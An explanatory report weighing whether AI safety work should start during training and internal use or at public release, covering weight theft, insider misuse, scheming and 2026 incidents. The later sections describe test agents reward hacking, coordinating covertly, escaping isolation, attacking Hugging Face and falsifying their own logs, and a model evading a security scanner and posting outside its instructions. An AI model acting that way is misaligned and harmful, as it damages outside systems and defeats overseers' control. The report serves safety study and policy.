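# Should AI safety work begin during training and testing, or only at public release?

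## What happens to an AI model before the public can use it?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as answering questions or writing software. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models spend months training and testing each one, and use it in their own work, before releasing it to the public. AI safety work is whatever a developer does to stop a model causing serious harm, either through its own actions or through misuse. It includes tests, training methods, security, monitoring and limits on use. Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that laws on frontier AI mostly concern models that outsiders can use. People disagree about whether safety work can also wait until release or has to begin during training.

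AI development follows a fairly fixed order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, lists six stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a usable system, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. The stages overlap, though, and developers go back and forth between them.

### Training

Before training, a developer gathers and filters data, secures computer chips and decides whether to go ahead. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can forecast what the model will be able to do and decide in advance how to respond if the forecast is right. Many companies publish such rules in a safety framework, a document that specifies which safeguards each capability requires and when. Twelve companies published or updated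 one in 2025.

A developer can reconsider whether to train a model after training has begun. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes a document of test results, called a system card, with each major model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company says its risk assessments also help it decide whether to continue a training run.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but at this stage that is normally only a few of the developer's own researchers. The model has no tools or access to other systems; it only takes in data and produces predictions.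 It has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer's available safeguards are to secure the weights and choose the training data carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to new evidence that careful choice of pretraining data can build strong protections into a model.

Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Some of this is further training on chosen examples. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human ratings for a conversational reply, or from a program that checks the answer for mathematics or code.

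Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model access to the files and commands it needs to practise tasks such as repairing software. The developer places it in a training environment, an isolated computer that holds what the task needs. The model acts in these environments far more often than people can watch. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of training episodes, had an earlier model summarise them, and gave the summaries to researchers to review.

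A score is also an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. A model that has to make a program pass its tests may write the expected answers directly into the program. Earning a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. It is one form of misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff check training environments for such loopholes before training begins, and that they found and fixed many but missed some.

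During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points. It may also keep a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests, including harmful ones. These copies make it harder to say whether "the model" is safe, because the checkpoints that employees use, testers examine and customers eventually get can differ in behaviour. The most severe incidents that Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview all involved earlier checkpoints, which employees were already using for real work before some of the model's most effective corrective training.

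### Tests before release

In pre-deployment testing, the developer's evaluators and some outsiders test a finished or nearly finished model before the public can use it. Much of this testing is for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as autonomous hacking or helping with biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, gave several external groups, including government bodies, access to Mythos Preview to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The model usually runs in an isolated system, with whatever tools the test requires.

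Developers often switch off refusal training for these tests because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to answer a question about a virus. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or extra training to draw out the most a model can do. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic ran several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, refined the prompts after failures, and reported the highest score that any version reached.

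Time limits what testers can do. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helps people with difficult laboratory plans. These took too long to wait for the final checkpoint, so the company used a helpful-only version of an earlier one and relied on automated scores to argue that its abilities were comparable to the final model's. This inference is reasonable, but the participants never used the final model.

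### Use inside the company

Internal deployment means using a model for real work only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development because the system is already performing tasks and generating value. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses a narrower definition that includes only models doing "privileged" work: AI research, producing training data, running evaluations, or maintaining the developer's core infrastructure.

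An internal model's users are employees, sometimes a single team, but the model often has wider access than at any other stage. Kwon and Casper write that an internal system may read private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do on the company's servers. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite the standing instructions that govern its behaviour.

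Companies often relax public-facing safeguards, such as refusals and content filters, for internal use, because the users are known staff and researchers get more out of a model that does what they ask. Protection then depends on access permissions, ordinary company security and whatever monitoring the developer has set up. In one of the better documented cases, Anthropic reported that staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, in some settings without frequent human involvement. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic concluded that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of the harmful courses of action it had analysed, including sabotage of safety research and the model copying its own weights out of the company.

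The length of this stage varies, and outsiders often do not know it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at weeks or months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Delaney and colleagues think the period has since shortened and cite three weeks of testing for GPT-5, but they add that this figure covers only the time one outside evaluator, METR, had access, so the true period may have been longer.

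### Outside access and public release

Before a general release, a developer often lets selected customers or researchers use the model on the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can monitor use and cut off a customer's access. What the model can reach now depends on the customer. For example, a bank that wants the model to find flaws in its software has to let the model read that software. Anthropic's terms limited outside users of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity work. The company also used classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests to a model and its responses, to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

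Public deployment, or public release, makes a model available to the general public as a product or as downloadable weights. A product usually carries the full set of safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers redirected requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to help detect misuse.

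Developers have much less control over a model when users can download its weights. Users run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it, and can remove its safeguards more easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot recall the model.

### The calendar for Claude Mythos Preview

During the training of Mythos Preview, early signs suggested very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held the first usable version of a model back from its internal coding tools for a 24-hour review. Earlier models had gone into internal use as soon as tests during training showed that a version was ready. During the review, a small group from several teams ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. Research leaders read the results and lifted the block, and an early version became available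 to staff on 24 February 2026.

The public first heard about the restricted programme six weeks later, on 7 April, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already used the model "for several weeks". Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Its safety framework had not required it to hold the model back.

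A model of the same class reached the public on 9 June. In the system card for the June release, Anthropic (2026) describes a new model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, with full safeguards, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of trusted organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) is therefore slightly inaccurate in presenting the release as the public version of a model that Anthropic had thought too disruptive to release less than three months before. The fifteen weeks between 24 February and 9 June are how long this level of ability stayed out of general use, not how long a single model stayed inside the company.

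The first period of public access was short. On 12 June the US government applied export controls after learning of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both configurations for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the date public access would resume, and a later notice on the same page confirms it.

### Three versions of the claim

People who want safety work to start "before release" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one proposal may offer little support for another.

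The most modest version of early safety work is to test a finished model for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and add the safeguards that the results call for, before the public can use it. Almost everyone agrees that developers should do this. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists internal safety evaluation before release among its baseline practices, its suggested minimum. Sixteen large AI companies promised to assess risks before deployment when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* comes closest to dissenting. It warns that holding a model back from the public while training and internal use continue at full speed widens the gap between what a company has and what everyone else has, though it does not object to testing itself.

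Protection before internal use goes further. It would require a developer to test a model, and have monitoring, permissions and security in place, before employees use it for real work. Delaney and colleagues ask for a written risk report, with an argument for why the model is safe to deploy, whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. People disagree about whether a model that only employees can use could do serious harm, and whether a check short enough for a company to tolerate would find the problem. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only through monitored internal use. This complicates the case for both sides, since one could conclude that the review was too short, or that a company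 learns more by watching a model at work. Anthropic kept the review for future models and set out to improve it.

The most demanding approach is for the developer to forecast dangerous capabilities before training begins and keep tests and safeguards going until it ends. The Seoul commitments require only part of this. In the passage that Delaney and colleagues quote, companies agree to assess risks before deployment, but before and during training they agree to do so only "as appropriate", which leaves much to their discretion. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) favours combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, because any single one may fail. However, prediction is difficult because new capabilities sometimes emerge without warning, and a forecast that is usually wrong would be a poor reason to delay an expensive run. Mythos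 Preview offers modest support for looking early, because Anthropic held the review in response to signs seen during training. *Beware delaying public deployment* has doubts about holding back releases, but it goes further than most developers do in arguing that a model that would pose unacceptable risk once deployed, inside the company or outside, might also be too dangerous to train.

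## Why might a safety check at public release come too late?

The case against waiting for release appears in compact form in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025. METR tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and its essay criticises an approach that METR's own earlier work had followed, in which developers and outside evaluators concentrate on testing a model before its launch. The argument runs roughly like this:

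1. A test just before sale suits a product whose main danger is to the customer. Manufacturers check toys for choking hazards before selling them, and an unsold toy chokes no one.
2. A powerful AI model can seriously harm people who never use it, even while only its developer has it. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. A test cannot prevent harm that happens before the test.
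4. So the developer of a powerful model needs safeguards that work during training and internal use, and a test at release is not enough.

METR thinks tests at release are probably necessary. But it also wants developers to put more effort into forecasting a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asks developers for better internal security and monitoring, and public rules on how they decide to go ahead.

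### Stolen weights

Theft can do harm before a model has any customers, even if the model itself never misbehaves. Once a training run has produced a capable checkpoint, the developer has a file worth stealing. An intruder, or an employee working for one, could copy the file to a machine outside the company and run the model there. The developer would then have no more control over it than over a model it had released for download. If the model can find flaws in software or help design a pathogen, the thief would have that ability too.

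RAND (2024), a US research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts to explain why model weights are an attractive target for theft. Stealing them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Apart from the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, it also counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

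METR also considers training a model much less reversible than using it. If customers misuse a model, the company can stop them by switching off their access, and it can end internal use in the same way. Stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because thieves can still steal the weights it has already produced. Deleting the weights would remove the danger only if nobody had already copied them, and few companies would want to throw away such an expensive model.

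Security has to be in place before the training run produces anything dangerous. RAND's list of places to protect starts with the training environment and also includes research, internal use and public services. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and giving staff ways to use a model that make it hard to copy. The weights of frontier models take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than the theft of a model's architecture, which an engineer could remember.

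The security a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND described 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers had already used against real targets. It also defined five levels of security. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed hackers, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

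Leading developers have not got beyond the middle of this scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the exact rating, but Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that the security for its most capable models did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown methods of attack, and that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

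*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, lists Anthropic's reasons for expecting theft of model weights to become harder to prevent. New computing sites come into use with uneven security, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Developers are also closing off easier ways to access a model's abilities, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Anthropic's current controls include a limit on how fast data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights.

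*Closing the AI Security Gap*, which also puts the leading companies at about level 3, argues that they should start by better protecting their internal models. These are often a company's most capable models, and researchers deliberately train some of them to misbehave in order to study the results. An unreleased model should also be easier to isolate, since it does not have to be online for customers at all hours. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached "Critical" capability or that the company expects to reach it, even if OpenAI never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that this rule could miss internal variants that nobody has evaluated.

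### Misuse by insiders

An employee with a political or financial motive might ask an internal model for help with something harmful, and a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse, would provide it. If the company doesn't log and review internal requests, colleagues may never notice. Outsiders may not even know that the model exists. METR also doubts that the public wants a few people to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system.

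*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes some less obvious forms of misuse. An employee who can edit a model's standing instructions could tell it always to act in that employee's interest. An employee with access to the next training run could alter the training data or the scoring to give the next model a hidden loyalty, which might persist through later generations. A test at release would come months after the tampering, and the testers would be looking for something an insider had deliberately hidden.

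Changing a model's instructions takes very little effort. Stix and colleagues mention reports that xAI's Grok 3 at one point had instructions to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed. Kwon and Casper note that an employee could also redirect an internal system by accident, with a badly written prompt.

"Insiders" can include many people who are not employees. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had reached the weights.

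According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and only the firms that hired them had vetted them. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped them from recording anything suspicious. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but the case weakens the assumption that a developer always knows who is using its models and which safeguards are running.

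A company can act in time against insiders by limiting access to people who need it, keeping records that users cannot switch off, reviewing unusual requests and requiring a second person to approve changes to training. METR also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. Stix and colleagues point out, though, that limiting access to a few senior people reduces the number of potential abusers but also the number of colleagues in a position to object. Ordinary good security is not enough, because RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders.

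### A model with unintended aims

METR's remaining route to harm is the most disputed, because it depends on how the model behaves. In this scenario, training leaves a model with an aim that differs from what its developers wanted. The developer then gives the model tools, to practise with during reinforcement learning or to do real work inside the company. The model uses them to pursue its aim, and nobody notices in time to stop it. It might, for example, sabotage AI research, copy the weights out of the company, or recruit human helpers through persuasion or coercion. Developers analyse such possibilities too, and Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview also considered whether the model could keep itself running inside the company without authorisation.

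Stix and colleagues give two main reasons why a model might acquire the wrong aim. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or a model may behave well in training but differently in situations that training did not cover. They also cite instrumental convergence, the more speculative idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones. For example, climbing a mountain and starting a company both require resources and freedom from interruption. An AI system with a harmless long-term goal might likewise try to acquire computing power or avoid being shut down, without malice or fear of death.

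Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a misaligned goal while pretending to be aligned. A scheming model could recognise a test and behave well because of it. Running the same test earlier would not solve this problem. Measures that don't depend on the model's honesty would protect better, such as limiting what it can access, monitoring its actions, and requiring human approval for risky ones. A developer needs these measures as soon as it gives the model tools.

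In 2025, Stix and colleagues could cite only clumsy scheming in controlled experiments. There is now stronger evidence that unreleased models, whatever their aims, can do harm outside the company developing them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, report that OpenAI models in internal testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has since written that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what it found later.

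### Models that help to build their successors

Stix and colleagues add a danger that METR mentions only briefly. A company that uses its best internal model for AI research can build a better model, which then takes over the research and helps build the next one. People do less of the work in each round and may understand less of the result.

This loop could cause trouble in two ways. A scheming model could use its research work to gain resources and influence, or to interfere with the models that come after it. Even if every model behaved well, progress could become too fast for governments and the public to prepare for. For the past decade, outsiders have been able to follow AI progress and make rough forecasts from public results, but they could not do this if most of the progress took place between models they had never seen. A test of the final product does not examine the process that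 produced it. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release, because decisions about internal models determine what the public will get and when.

The loop could also give one company a great deal of power. A company with a few hundred AI researchers might gain the equivalent of tens of millions. Stix and colleagues suggest that it might then stop releasing its best models, because it might gain far more from using them itself than from selling access, and selling would also help competitors. They fear that the company could then build up economic and political power that nobody outside could see or check, which could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. A test at release would not help if the model were never released. Stix and colleagues propose safeguards including a board to oversee internal deployment, emergency plans agreed with governments, and confidential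 reports to selected officials before a company starts to use such a model.

Anthropic already uses AI models for much of its coding, including one it has not released. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report as saying that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code added to its main software. This has made the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe it was yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, and which does much of the company's coding and data generation together with Mythos 5.

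These facts support the claim about research better than the claim about power. Models are clearly helping to build their successors, and some of these models may never reach the public. But Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2, said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell, and described the improvement as smaller than the earlier one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It is still only a forecast that a company will quietly outgrow all outside control. However, outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic told them, and they would have little chance of finding out if a company kept such a model secret.

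### What the argument depends on

A test cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Most of METR's other premises are empirical and hold only for some models. The most important is that the model is powerful enough to do serious harm. The theft of a weak model is mainly a commercial loss, and a rogue employee would gain little from one. METR is concerned with models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. A developer therefore has to know roughly what a model can do before deciding how much early protection it needs, which is one reason METR wants earlier tests and better forecasts.

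The danger added by the theft of an unreleased model also depends on how much more capable it is than the best model anyone can download. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rates GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, as capable as Mythos 5. If so, stealing Mythos 5 would add little danger. The case for guarding an unreleased model is strongest when it is well ahead of everything the public can use.

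The likelihood of theft is hard to estimate. RAND warns that the public hears about only some attacks and that the most advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years. A lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it doesn't prove danger either. Independent attempts to break into a developer's systems would be more informative, and the assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic would be more convincing if RAND had been able to look inside the companies.

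Weights can also be stolen after release if the company keeps them private, so the risk of theft supports security throughout a model's life more than any particular date for a safety test. The argument about insiders does concern timing. According to METR, pre-deployment testing does nothing to prevent internal misuse if it takes place after internal use has begun. A company could therefore meet part of this objection by running its usual tests a few weeks earlier, before employees get the model. Earlier testing would not help with anything the model did during training, and the company would still need to monitor employees' use.

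METR argues, partly on moral grounds, that if a company imposes risks on the public, the public deserves to know what the company is doing about them. It gives the example of an image generator without safeguards. People who don't know that such a tool can produce photorealistic pictures of anything are easier to fool, because they have less reason to be suspicious of what they see. METR accepts that secrecy about a model gives some protection against thieves, and it does not ask companies to announce every capability at once.

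### Pathogens and nuclear technology

METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment. The comparison is apt here because pathogens and nuclear technology can cause harm before they are deployed. A virus can escape from a laboratory that never meant to release it, and a reactor under development can harm people who would never be its customers. Kwon and Casper add that US nuclear inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

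Stealing an AI model is more like stealing a pathogen than stealing nuclear material. Nuclear material is scarce and hard to move, and a theft leaves less of it behind. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Similarly, a thief can grow a pathogen from a small sample. Stix and colleagues looked at seven regulated fields, including nuclear reactors, aircraft and medicines, and concluded that biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides were the closest to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm could spread. Rules in the fields they reviewed commonly require a risk assessment, limit access, and oblige organisations to share safety information with selected authorities.

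The comparison with virus laboratories is a weaker guide to how strict the rules should be. A laboratory that works with a dangerous virus usually knows which virus it has, and doctors know what the disease does to people. A developer starting a training run does not know exactly what the model will be able to do, and most models turn out to be far less dangerous than a deadly virus. Strict containment would also disrupt everyday work more at an AI company, because thousands of employees may use the model for ordinary tasks. These differences are a reason to match protection to a model's measured or forecast abilities, as safety frameworks roughly try to do, rather than to wait for release.

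Medicine may be a better comparison. METR lists clinical trials of medical devices among the tests that protect customers before a sale. But trials expose people to a product before it goes on sale, and Kwon and Casper note that US drug companies must send regulators their trial plans and results before and during testing. So oversight can begin well before a product reaches the market, even when the main danger is to customers.

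### Harms that begin with outside access

Many of the harms people associate with AI cannot happen until outsiders can use a model. The table lists the earliest stage at which each risk could realistically arise and a safeguard that could be in place by then.

| Risk | Earliest stage | Safeguard that could act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Pretraining, once a capable checkpoint exists | Security around the weights |
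| Misuse by insiders | Pretraining for a few researchers; internal deployment for most staff | Access limits, records and review |
| Harmful action by a model with unintended aims | Post-training, once the model has tools | Isolation, limited permissions and monitoring |
| Models shaping their successors | Internal deployment | Tests before internal use and human review of research |
| Power that outsiders cannot see | Internal deployment | Reports to government and independent oversight |
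| Copying of abilities through a model's answers | Limited outside access | Customer checks and limits on what the model reveals |
| Mass misuse | Public deployment | Refusal training, classifiers and account bans |
| Harm to ordinary users | Public deployment | Product testing before release |

Ordinary users may get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot or become too dependent on it. Employees can have the same problems, but there are few of them and they usually know the product is unfinished. A test before release is early enough to prevent nearly all of these harms, as it is for a car or a toy.

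Testing before release can also help prevent mass misuse. METR agrees that it can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime and stop knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from spreading widely. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that AI helps attackers at many stages of an attack, not only in finding flaws. In an example from CyberScoop involving groups linked to the ShinyHunters criminals, AI agents did nearly all the work of a breach in about 34 hours. The breach ended with the publication of more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations. Criminals operating at this scale need access to a model, and most of them can only get it once a model is public.

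Outside access also lets people copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, someone collects many of a model's answers and trains another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US security agencies have warned that Chinese AI companies are doing this to US frontier models. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. Anthropic estimates that a successful attack needs about 10,000 conversations or more. It now shortens and rewrites some of the reasoning that its newest public model shows to users. A model that only employees can use is largely safe from this kind of copying, so these defences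 can wait until the first outside customers get access.

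## What have models done before release?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute each disclosed that AI models had attacked real computer systems during tests. OpenAI also reported pausing its staff's use of a model that had overstepped its instructions. Some of these models were already public, and at least two were research models their developers did not plan to release. The cases are the best evidence so far on whether a model can harm outsiders before its public release, although in most of them testers had asked the model to hack something.

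### The attack on Hugging Face

Before releasing its models, OpenAI measures how well they can hack so it can decide which safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof that it got in. OpenAI ran the test on isolated machines without direct internet access. As developers often do in such tests, it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

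Two models took part in the attack. One was OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards. The other was an internal research model of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. A small number of staff used it for research. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each a separate running copy of a model with its own task and tools. Some had budgets large enough to keep working for days.

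The warning signs had begun two months earlier, during training. OpenAI later established that on 8 May an agent tried to get onto the internet because its spreadsheet task depended on files it could not reach. The attempt failed. On 12 May another agent in a similar position left a note on a shared internal service, asking whether any other agent had the file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

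OpenAI had its clearest chance to stop on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in the research network. Staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and trying to reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their heavy traffic took the shared service offline late on 4 July. Investigators then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the route it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, before its incident managers understood that agents had been cooperating.

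OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own, and it concerns how a new system would handle a case the company already knew about. Better detection would not have helped on 27 June, because the alarm worked and staff let the run continue.

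By 8 July, agents in the new runs were online again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They got from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also misused an account at another company and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service.

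Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken control of parts of its research systems. Some of those agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they realised that the attack had probably come from their own test. They stopped the test, told Hugging Face, and made the incident public the next day. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

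### An outside count of the agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' written reasoning and actions. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the research model.

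Twelve hundred agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. But of the 533 active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% took part in it. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others in turn passed on parts of their work. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the rest could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

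Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They sought test records stored on Hugging Face that might help them understand how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The attack was also pointless, because they had already worked out the correct flags and were trying to get past a check on their methods that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI did not run.

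OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, saying that the agents were looking for the solutions themselves. Either way, this was reward hacking, and neither account describes a plan that went beyond the test. OpenAI also found that such cheating became more common as it trained the research model.

Faulty tasks clearly contributed. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than customers can buy, to measure the most they could do.

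Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering these records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. The agents wrote that they wanted to mislead the automatic scorer. The investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to mislead people, but had to rely on the same records to judge this.

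There are other reasons for caution about the report. OpenAI agreed the questions and dates with the investigators in advance and could remove confidential information. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of what the agents were thinking, because the investigators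 could check the counts against the message board.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew that its models were attacking another company.

### A model that would not give up

OpenAI paused another internal deployment because of tasks in which, unlike with the Hugging Face agents, it had not asked for any hacking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and a limited group of staff were using it under monitoring.

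In one task, the model looked for a way to train a small language model in fewer steps on a public benchmark called the NanoGPT speedrun, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then posted the result on GitHub.

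OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen it. Several later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Publishing a better way to train a small model probably did no harm, but OpenAI could not have taken back confidential information either.

In another task, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. A safeguard that checked actions one at a time could have allowed each step, even though nobody would have approved the result.

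OpenAI's tests had not caught any of this beforehand. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then let a limited group use the model again. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems generous in at least one case. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it could stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

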